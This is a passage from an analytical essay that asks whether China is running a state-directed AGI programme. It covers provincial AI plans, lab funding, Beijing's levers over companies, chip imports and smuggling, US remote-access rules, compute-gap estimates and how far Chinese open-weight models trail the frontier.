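Most provincial mentions of defence came from places with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, that hoped to sell AI to the armed forces. Only about half of the provinces set output targets, yet their targets for 2020 added up to nearly three times the national target. The provinces also wrote far more about applications than about basic theory, even though central planners had made basic theory a priority. Khanal and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI is not a coherent, well-coordinated national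 effort.

But the same study also contains evidence of Beijing's influence. Jiangxi province published its own AI plan about six weeks after the national one, and most other provinces did so within two years. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, calls this a "lead geese effect", in which the provinces follow Beijing. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some of the fastest provinces copied the central plan to show loyalty. Beijing got the provinces to work on AI, but they mostly wanted AI for local growth.

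### Anhui's two plans

Both sides cite Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai. Johnson includes its plan for general AI among the evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Lin, citing a different Anhui plan, writes that it explicitly gives regional competition as the reason for the province's investments, not national security or Beijing's directives.

Lin's claim comes from Khanal and colleagues, who found that Anhui's planners named regional competition as "a main reason" for their plan, because other provinces already had plans. Lin presents it as the only reason. The study gives conflicting dates for the plan, but its search for documents ended in May 2023, five months before Anhui published the plan Johnson cites. The plan Lin refers to is almost certainly the one described in Xinhua's *E China Anhui releases a new-generation AI industry plan* (2018).

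| | Plan of 2018 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "New-generation" AI industry | "General" AI (通用人工智能) |
| Main target | Output of 150 billion yuan in 2030 | The country's leading models by 2025 |
| Stated motive | Regional competition, among others | National strategy and the province's own lead |
| Who relies on it | Lin | Johnson |

The science bureau of Xuancheng (宣城市科学技术局), a city in Anhui, has posted the full text of the later plan, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023). Parts of it support Johnson. Anhui's officials invoke Xi's instructions on AI and promise to "serve national strategy". Besides large language models, they want to try brain-inspired systems, robots and symbolic reasoning as routes to general AI, and hope to lead international research in the field.

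Most of Anhui's plan is about getting ahead of other provinces. Officials want Anhui to be the first province to enter "the era of general AI" and to attract AI companies, data suppliers and skilled people. The plan gives Anhui's own general model priority access to the province's computing power. It does not name the model, but the officials probably mean Spark, made by iFlytek, a speech technology company in Hefei, the provincial capital. They call their approach "government-guided, market-led".

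They also wanted competition within the province. Anhui would reserve 10% of its planned computing capacity for new Chinese chip suppliers and run a "horse race" among them, buying more from those whose chips worked best.

The officials use 通用人工智能 mainly for large models and their applications. They wanted models with hundreds of billions of parameters that would lead China in language, reasoning and programming, followed by versions for electric cars, marketing, medicine, schools and the courts. They set no test for human-level ability. Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) reports a target of 14,000 petaflops of computing power by 2025. If the officials measured computing power at the precision common in training, the target equals the output of about 14,000 Nvidia H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take all of those chips about seven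 months.

Anhui's spending since then has gone largely to applications. The plan included an AI investment fund of at least 20 billion yuan. Separately, the province had paid out 308 million yuan (about $43 million) under its special policies for general AI by December 2025 (洪, *2025全国通用人工智能创新应用大赛圆满收官*, 2025). Those policies now offer up to 1 million yuan for an outstanding application (Anhui Provincial People's Government, *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation*, 2025). More than 1,300 teams have entered Anhui's general AI contest, over 80% of them from other provinces. The 2025 contest had sections for tourism and the metaverse, and local governments signed provisional agreements to bring more than 30 of its projects to Anhui.

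Anhui took its subject from national policy, as Johnson says, and it also wanted to beat its neighbours, as Lin says. Neither plan is good evidence of a national project to build AGI. Anhui used a fashionable term to attract companies, as another province might have done with electric cars.

### The labs that want AGI

Some Chinese companies want AGI in the full sense. DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, is the best-known example. Liang built the lab with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and could ignore outside investors for years. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang restated the goal of AGI to investors in May 2026 and chose to lead the company's first outside funding round himself, which helped him keep control.

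DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a single round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the backers. The sum is more than 50 times what ChinaTalk's sceptic thought China had spent on its earlier AI megaproject. It is also about a fifth of the $75 billion that a Chinese Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year, although DeepSeek will presumably spend it over several years.

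Alibaba pays for its models out of a much larger business. In the first quarter of 2026, its cloud division had revenue of 41.6 billion yuan, up 38% from a year earlier, and 9 billion of that came from AI products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that "AGI is a certainty" and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wu has a commercial reason to say so, because his company rents out computing power and customers who expect superintelligence will want to rent more of it. Johnson, however, presents Wu's statements as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

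The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu say their mission is to reach AGI by making language models larger, according to American Affairs. This puts them closer to the American labs than to Beijing's state-backed institutes, many of which prefer robots and brain-inspired systems. Moonshot's early money came partly from a competitor, Alibaba, which disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36%. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3 under a licence that lets smaller organisations run the model themselves but restricts large cloud companies from selling it as a service. Zhipu took money from city governments and then listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

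Founders have good reasons to exaggerate, since the promise of AGI attracts investors and researchers. Liang is more convincing than most because he was pursuing AGI while still paying for the research himself.

The American race shows that companies can pursue AGI without a government order. Like American labs, Chinese labs now have founders who believe in AGI and investors willing to pay for it, but they have far fewer chips and depend more on official permission. The line between private and public is also less clear in China, because state-backed investors have put money into both DeepSeek and Zhipu. These investors may want AGI, or they may just want a share in a company whose value is rising quickly.

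### What Beijing can do to the labs

The Chinese government has several ways to restrain AI companies, and it has used all of them on technology firms.

In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, from selling about $35 billion of shares. Chinese companies must also register with the securities regulator before they list abroad. A lab that plans to pay for its research by selling shares therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

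In 2021 a state-owned investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board, which gave the state some influence in the company at very little cost. The state-backed investors in DeepSeek might gain similar influence, depending on the terms they agreed with Liang.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained.

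The clearest case of state intervention in chip purchases is the central government's limit on imports of Nvidia's H200, reported by Brookings. Cities use gentler methods. Beijing's municipal government, for example, refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese-made chips and 30% on foreign ones.

**Licences.** Companies need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, as Baidu's long wait with ERNIE showed.

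These are mostly powers to block things, such as a share sale, a trip or a shipment of chips. There is no public example of officials telling a private lab which model to train or ordering two labs to combine their computing power. Lin's claim that Beijing cannot fully control the competition is true of prices and salaries but less true of chips, where one decision in Beijing affected every lab in the country.

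Beijing may be tightening its control over AI. Adam Bartley argues that the picture of a fragmented Chinese state is out of date, because the Party now treats AI as a security issue and presses provinces and private firms to serve national goals. DeepSeek's new investors fit this argument, but falling prices and the bidding for researchers fit it only if Beijing wants them.

### Competition as a method

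Beijing may want at least some of this competition. American Affairs describes rivalry between provinces as the normal way that China carries out national priorities. Beijing names an industry, the provinces try different policies, and officials elsewhere copy the ones that work. National funding also encourages competition, because provinces that want a share of the 60 billion yuan in the National AI Industry Investment Fund usually have to add their own money, and their leaders then need results to show for it. In this account, the competition that Lin sees as a failure of China's industrial policy is part of how that policy works.

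There are good reasons for this view. Many provinces backed solar panel and electric car makers at the same time, and China came to dominate both industries after much waste. Competition has also led some places to specialise without orders from Beijing. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west, has no leading AI company, but its cheap hydroelectric power and mild climate made it a hub for data centres.

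But Beijing did not want all the duplication that resulted. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials kept choosing the same few industries, including AI and computing power, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" For data centres, the central government has supplemented competition since 2022 with a national scheme to send computing work from the coast to eight planned hubs, several of them in western provinces with spare land and energy.

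Xi's complaint doesn't rule out a policy of competition, because a government can want rivalry and still think there is too much of it. American Affairs is probably right about how the system works, and Lin is right that Beijing cannot choose all the results. Lin's strongest evidence, the price wars and the poaching, concerns private companies, and provincial promotion contests do little to explain either.

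If Beijing made AGI a measure of officials' success, the provinces would probably respond within months, as they did in 2017. They would announce funds, contests, vouchers and data centres, and most would want their own AGI company. This would put a lot of money into AI but also scatter chips and researchers across some 30 provinces, even though the largest training runs need them in one place. To build a single AGI project, Beijing would have to stop the provinces from competing and tell most of them to give up their chips.

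## Where the money and computing power go

A crash programme to build AGI would need so much money and so many chips that it should leave traces in company accounts, trade statistics and complaints from rival labs. If China had such a programme, much of the country's AI spending would come from the state, and one project would hold a large share of the best chips.

### American and Chinese spending

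Four American cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Brookings. That is about $160 billion a quarter.

Chinese companies spend far less, but their spending is growing quickly. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose from 31.5 billion yuan in the quarter ending September 2025 to 50.5 billion ($7.5 billion) a year later. Tencent's cash payments grew by 257% over the same period, to 63.6 billion yuan, according to the financial news service 华尔街见闻. That growth implies payments of about 18 billion yuan a year earlier.

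Alibaba and Tencent's combined spending for the quarter was 131.9 billion yuan, or about $20 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增，但市场未买账，互联网双雄市值蒸发5万亿，今日遭遇黑色星期四* (2026), though the figure seems to include more than cash payments for Tencent. This is about 12% of the American companies' quarterly rate. ByteDance is privately held and doesn't publish quarterly accounts, but even if it spent as much as the other two combined, the three would reach only about a quarter of the American rate.

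If Alibaba and Tencent kept up this pace for a full year, they would spend about 530 billion yuan, almost what a Manhattan Project would cost China in its peak year. The American plans come to roughly 2% of American output, five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Private companies now spend on this scale for commercial reasons, so a large total is no longer a sign of a crash programme. It matters more who pays and whether the chips go to one user.

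Alibaba and Tencent are spending as businesses do. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba spent more than 118 billion yuan in two quarters, nearly twice the average pace of its three-year plan to invest 380 billion. Higher prices for chip components caused part of the increase. Alibaba expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow after that. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that its new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI products, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Both companies expect to spend less after 2028, but they may not buy less computing power, because Lau also expects prices to fall sharply.

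### What the state pays for

The strongest recent claim about state support comes from two US congressional committees, which say that leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the claim in November 2026 in a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which has an annex on state support for AI developers.

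State shareholders may get a say in what a lab does, but a computing subsidy only lowers its costs. The subsidies are also small next to the cost of training a frontier model. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Hangzhou's largest voucher, worth about $1.1 million, would pay for less than 1% of that.

Large companies can cover their losses without the state. Alibaba's AI lab and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September, three times as much as a year earlier. The whole group made an operating profit of 29.1 billion yuan that quarter, 饶 reports, and it had raised HK$80 billion from a share sale in August. Younger labs have no online shopping business to support them, so state investors probably matter more.

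| Spending | Who pays | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American cloud companies, 2026 plans | Private companies | AI, mostly data centres | $650 billion |
| Alibaba and Tencent, one quarter of 2026 | Private companies | Data centres and chips | 131.9 billion yuan (about $20 billion) |
| DeepSeek's 2026 funding round | Private and state-backed investors | A lab that wants AGI | Nearly $16 billion |
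| National AI Industry Investment Fund | The state and its partners | Many AI companies | 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) |
| Third "Big Fund", set up in 2024 | Mostly the state | Chips | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |

The third Big Fund is nearly six times as large as the national AI fund, which equals only about six weeks of Alibaba's and Tencent's capital spending. Even if we count the whole AI fund and all of DeepSeek's round as state money for models, and assume that the companies spend both within a year, the total is only about $25 billion, a third of what a Chinese Manhattan Project would spend in its peak year. Provincial governments add more, but they divide it among their own favourites.

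The committees themselves argue that Beijing wants cheap models to win global market share and make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. If they are right, the state is subsidising exports, as it did with solar panels. The money could help a lab that wants AGI, but Beijing would have reason to spend it even if it thought AGI was impossible.

### Many data centres, no single project

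China's computing power is as scattered as its public money. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan's remedies, besides the national computing network, include more central control over where new data centres go and a move to public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. The move to the cloud could free many chips. Cloud use is only about 28% in China, compared with 60% in the United States, and a chip in a government office can sit idle while a lab elsewhere needs it.

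The national network could use such chips, but it is poorly suited to training a frontier model. During training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and then combine their corrections to the model. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one set of corrections is about 1 terabyte, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it between two cities at 400 gigabits a second would take 20 seconds, and a long training run may repeat the exchange hundreds of thousands of times. Labs can reduce the traffic by combining corrections less often, but they usually keep the chips for a large run on one site or a few closely connected ones.

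Answering users' questions is easier to spread out because each question needs only a few chips for a short time. The network is therefore better suited to a policy of putting AI to use than to a race to AGI.

There is no public sign that Beijing has given any one model priority access to the country's chips. Anhui gave its favoured model priority within the province, but Alibaba and Tencent are building their own clusters to train rival models. Alibaba also has its own chip designer, T-Head, whose next chip, the Zhenwu V900, should enter mass production in early 2027. T-Head presumably competes with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese manufacturing capacity and memory. A central authority trying to reach AGI quickly would probably have picked one chip family and one lab, or at least stopped the companies from bidding against each other.

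### The licensed chips that Beijing limited

China still depends heavily on American technology. Even if Huawei doubled its production of AI chips in 2027, it would provide only about 2% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese labs can try to make up the difference by buying American chips under licence, buying smuggled ones or renting them abroad.

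The legal route to American chips widened on 13 January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the H200 as just below the American frontier.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that selling China as many H200 chips as Washington would allow could raise the country's total processing power to more than 3.5 times its projected 2026 level. It also estimates that with 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek alone could have matched Colossus 2, a giant data centre belonging to the American lab xAI, as it stood in March.

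David Feith notes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. But Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect China's own chip industry.

The restrictions hold back AI labs and help Chinese chipmakers. A lab that can't buy an H200 has to wait, or buy a weaker Chinese chip and adapt its software. Buying the Chinese chip gives Huawei or another supplier the money and experience to improve. Beijing was willing to slow its AI labs to build up its chip industry, which fits a crash programme in chips much better than a race to AGI. Slowing the labs for a few years makes sense if Beijing expects the contest to last for decades.

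### The smuggled chips

The restrictions on H200s were also less complete in practice than on paper. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite American restrictions. If all of them were H100s, which each need about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of cooling and networking, that would be more than 1 million chips. This would exceed Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026, measured in H100 equivalents.

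The public evidence comes from customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the difference arises because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, even if it came through Malaysia. But servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

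The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate relies partly on private sources. Still, the high average price is hard to explain without a large number of AI machines.

These imports make it less clear that Beijing is determined to do without American chips. The servers appeared in China's official statistics, so its customs officers had at least some chance to notice them. Beijing may have tolerated the trade because it helped the labs without giving Nvidia an official place in the market, or different parts of the government may have had different goals.

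Smuggled chips would also be the easiest way to supply a secret AGI project, because outsiders don't know who owns most of them. A tenth of the estimated total would be about 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The known company accounts don't rule out such a project. But a project of this size would have to hide its researchers and a 150-megawatt power supply, and no public evidence suggests that one exists.

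### Rented chips and Megaspeed

Chinese companies could also use American chips without bringing them into China. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a lab in Beijing, which would send its data and instructions over the internet. American rules governed where the chips went but did not cover much of this remote use.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the best-known case. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had passed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The sums are uncertain. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than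 $7 billion in chip sales to China, while the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives $10 billion.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with them and will probably not get one (Annabelle Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not find that they had done so (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws. Investigations continue in the United States and Singapore.

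The case would be stronger evidence of a state programme if Chinese officials had directed the purchases. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a Megaspeed executive as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, but no public evidence has established that the executive is one. The list includes an Alibaba subsidiary, which suggests a simpler motive, since Alibaba is short of chips and has customers waiting.

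### The November rule

A week before the blacklisting, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved against renting more generally. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

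- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.
- Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American customers.

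"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A lab with that many would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Renting a few hundred chips at each of several linked data centres doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts those chips together.

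Companies reacted to the rule within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But the analysts point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might cut its long-term targets for computing power because of changing rules around the world. Alibaba now expects its cloud revenue to grow 30% to 45% in its next financial year, while investors had expected more than 50%, according to 华尔街见闻. One of its managers said any delay to new models would be short because T-Head's chips could fully support very large training runs from early 2027. This suggests Alibaba had relied on foreign chips for at least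 some of its largest runs.

Tencent expects less disruption because its cloud mainly runs finished models, which Chinese chips handle well. It also expects the new restrictions to speed up the shift to Chinese suppliers. Washington and Beijing are now both pushing Chinese labs towards domestic chips, but neither can make the factories produce them faster.

### Two futures for the compute gap

How far China's computing power falls behind will depend on American policy and Chinese factories. In December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds modelled two possible policies in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. They compared all the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

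In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China. Chinese companies can rent American chips, but only through large American cloud providers, which Washington can supervise. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has one version in which China's chip production grows well and another in which it struggles.

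| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production struggles | Gap in 2030 if it grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to American chips | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, the gap in 2027 would be about half as large. By 2030, Chinese chip production could affect the gap as much as American policy does. Under strict enforcement, the gap would be 17-fold if Chinese production is weak and 5-fold if it is strong. China would be about as far behind with strong factories and strict American controls as with weak factories and supervised access. Beijing is investing in chips partly to protect itself against the stricter policy.

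Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing alliances in the White House could keep Washington from committing to either. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has only begun to do.

### Turning a ratio into time

A gap of 7 times sounds enormous, but the frontier moves so quickly that American companies had a seventh of their present computing power not very long ago. Suppose that frontier compute grows g-fold each year and that the leader has R times as much as the follower. After t years of growth, the leader's compute has multiplied by gᵗ, so it was at the follower's present level when gᵗ equalled R. This gives:

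delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

The forecast that developers could train models with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030 provides a value for g. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this means seven years of growth, and the seventh root of 10,000 is about 3.7. For a gap of 7 times:

ln 7 ÷ ln 3.7 ≈ 1.95 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.5 years

The number of chips used to train a model would grow more slowly than the total computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that GPT-4 needed about 25,000 chips and that a model in 2030 might need millions. If it needed 2 million, the number of chips would have grown by about 1.9 times a year, and the rest of the growth in computing power would have to come from faster chips and longer training runs.

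The delay depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Rhodium's ratios cover all installed computing power, which may grow more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, so the table also shows the delay if compute only doubles each year.

| Gap | Delay if compute grows 3.7-fold a year | Delay if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 19 months |
| 5 times | 15 months | 28 months |
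| 7 times | 18 months | 34 months |
| 12 times | 23 months | 43 months |
| 17 times | 26 months | 49 months |

The formula shows how long ago the leader had the follower's present compute, not when the follower will catch up. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the lag stays the same. The formula also assumes steady growth, although a shortage of electricity or money could slow the leader. A lag in compute doesn't necessarily mean an equal lag in model quality, because a follower can use better methods or learn from the leader's models.

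The biggest limitation is that national totals don't show how each country divides its chips. If the United States has 7 times China's computing power but splits it equally among five companies, each company has 1.4 times the Chinese total. A project in which Beijing pooled every chip available to Chinese companies would then be only about three months behind each American company at the faster growth rate. If five Chinese labs instead split those chips equally, each would be 18 months behind its American counterpart.

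A crash programme could therefore shorten the delay considerably without making new chips, an advantage China has not yet used. Beijing would gain less than calculated, because its chips are of different types and spread across many places. It could pool rented chips only with their foreign owners' consent. This matters most in Rhodium's first scenario, where China looks closest to catching up partly because its companies rent computing power that Washington could cut off.

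## How far behind Chinese models are, and how they keep up

Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American labs, but their best models are only months behind. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

Most of the estimates are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are Chinese, so the estimates also indicate how far China is behind the frontier. They leave out any better model that a Chinese company keeps to itself.

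### What the estimates measure

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a public closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

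By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Any such estimate grows by a day each day and drops when the follower releases a new model. It also depends on which date counts as the release. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported the launch on 27 October, before the weights were public. Using that date gives a gap of only about eight weeks.

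The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much longer delay. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity. It combined the results with a statistical model from exam research. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

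V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three mathematics benchmarks, which were too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

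A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Labs can practise for a public test, and its questions may end up in their training data by accident. American labs have the same opportunity, so the pattern suggests that Chinese labs focus more on the skills that public tests measure.

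Cybersecurity estimates mostly fall in between. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had found that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January.

One reason for the larger gap may be that a cyberattack takes many steps, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 32-step attack in 72% of attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds in only 38%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, used a simulated attack of that length. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between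 steps 28 and 29.

### The gap since DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By Raschka's method, it was 130 days behind the frontier, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model that reasoned at length before answering. The table lists the main Chinese models since then.

| Model | Weights public | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days (Raschka) |
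| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity (CAISI) |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days (Raschka) |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days (Raschka) |

The figures for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found it comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

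Raschka's three figures suggest that Chinese labs are catching up, but other series don't all show this. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025, which had narrowed to 4–7 months by July 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had "broadly held" since then. On three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June, even though Moonshot had said it deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

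Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but a few strong releases can easily distort such a short trend.

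Old benchmarks can also make a follower seem to have caught up when it has not. SemiAnalysis calculates that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024 on benchmarks suited to that generation of models, but by then OpenAI had moved on to o1.

Chinese models have stayed between two and ten months behind the frontier for almost two years, while the frontier has moved a long way. That is roughly what one would expect from a fast follower. The leading Chinese lab has changed often. Between April and July 2026, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each released what was then the strongest open-weight or Chinese model, which looks more like rivalry than a single national project.

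### Models that outsiders cannot use

All of Raschka's comparisons are with public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A better estimate would be:

real gap ≈ public gap + time the American lab held its model back − time the Chinese lab held back its own

The gap can be much larger when the comparison includes models that aren't publicly available. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public model in CAISI's comparison, and 21% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

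Outsiders cannot measure a model that a lab has never announced, though they at least knew that Mythos Preview existed. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but competition gives them little reason to delay releasing them. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

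### How a follower saves time

If compute alone determined progress, a sevenfold American advantage would put Chinese labs 18 months or more behind. The actual gap is smaller, partly because following the frontier takes less compute than advancing it.

Much of the saving comes from knowing what works. If a leader tests ten equally expensive ideas and only one works, a follower that knows which one can avoid 90% of the cost. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that long reasoning improved answers, though it still had to work out the details for R1 because OpenAI had not published o1's training method.

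Published research helps Chinese labs work out the technical details. American companies now reveal little about their best models, but Chinese labs publish a lot and learn from each other. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, for example, describes how Zhipu adapted a DeepSeek technique so that GLM-5.2 could handle longer texts.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that matches a model eight months later needs about half as much compute as the original developer did. Some improvements don't require a new base model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3, announced two months after GLM-5.2, used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training on particular tasks.

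Researchers who change companies bring knowledge that isn't in published papers. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent.

### Distillation

A lab can also learn directly from a stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". In its fullest form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text. Training reduces this quantity:

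loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

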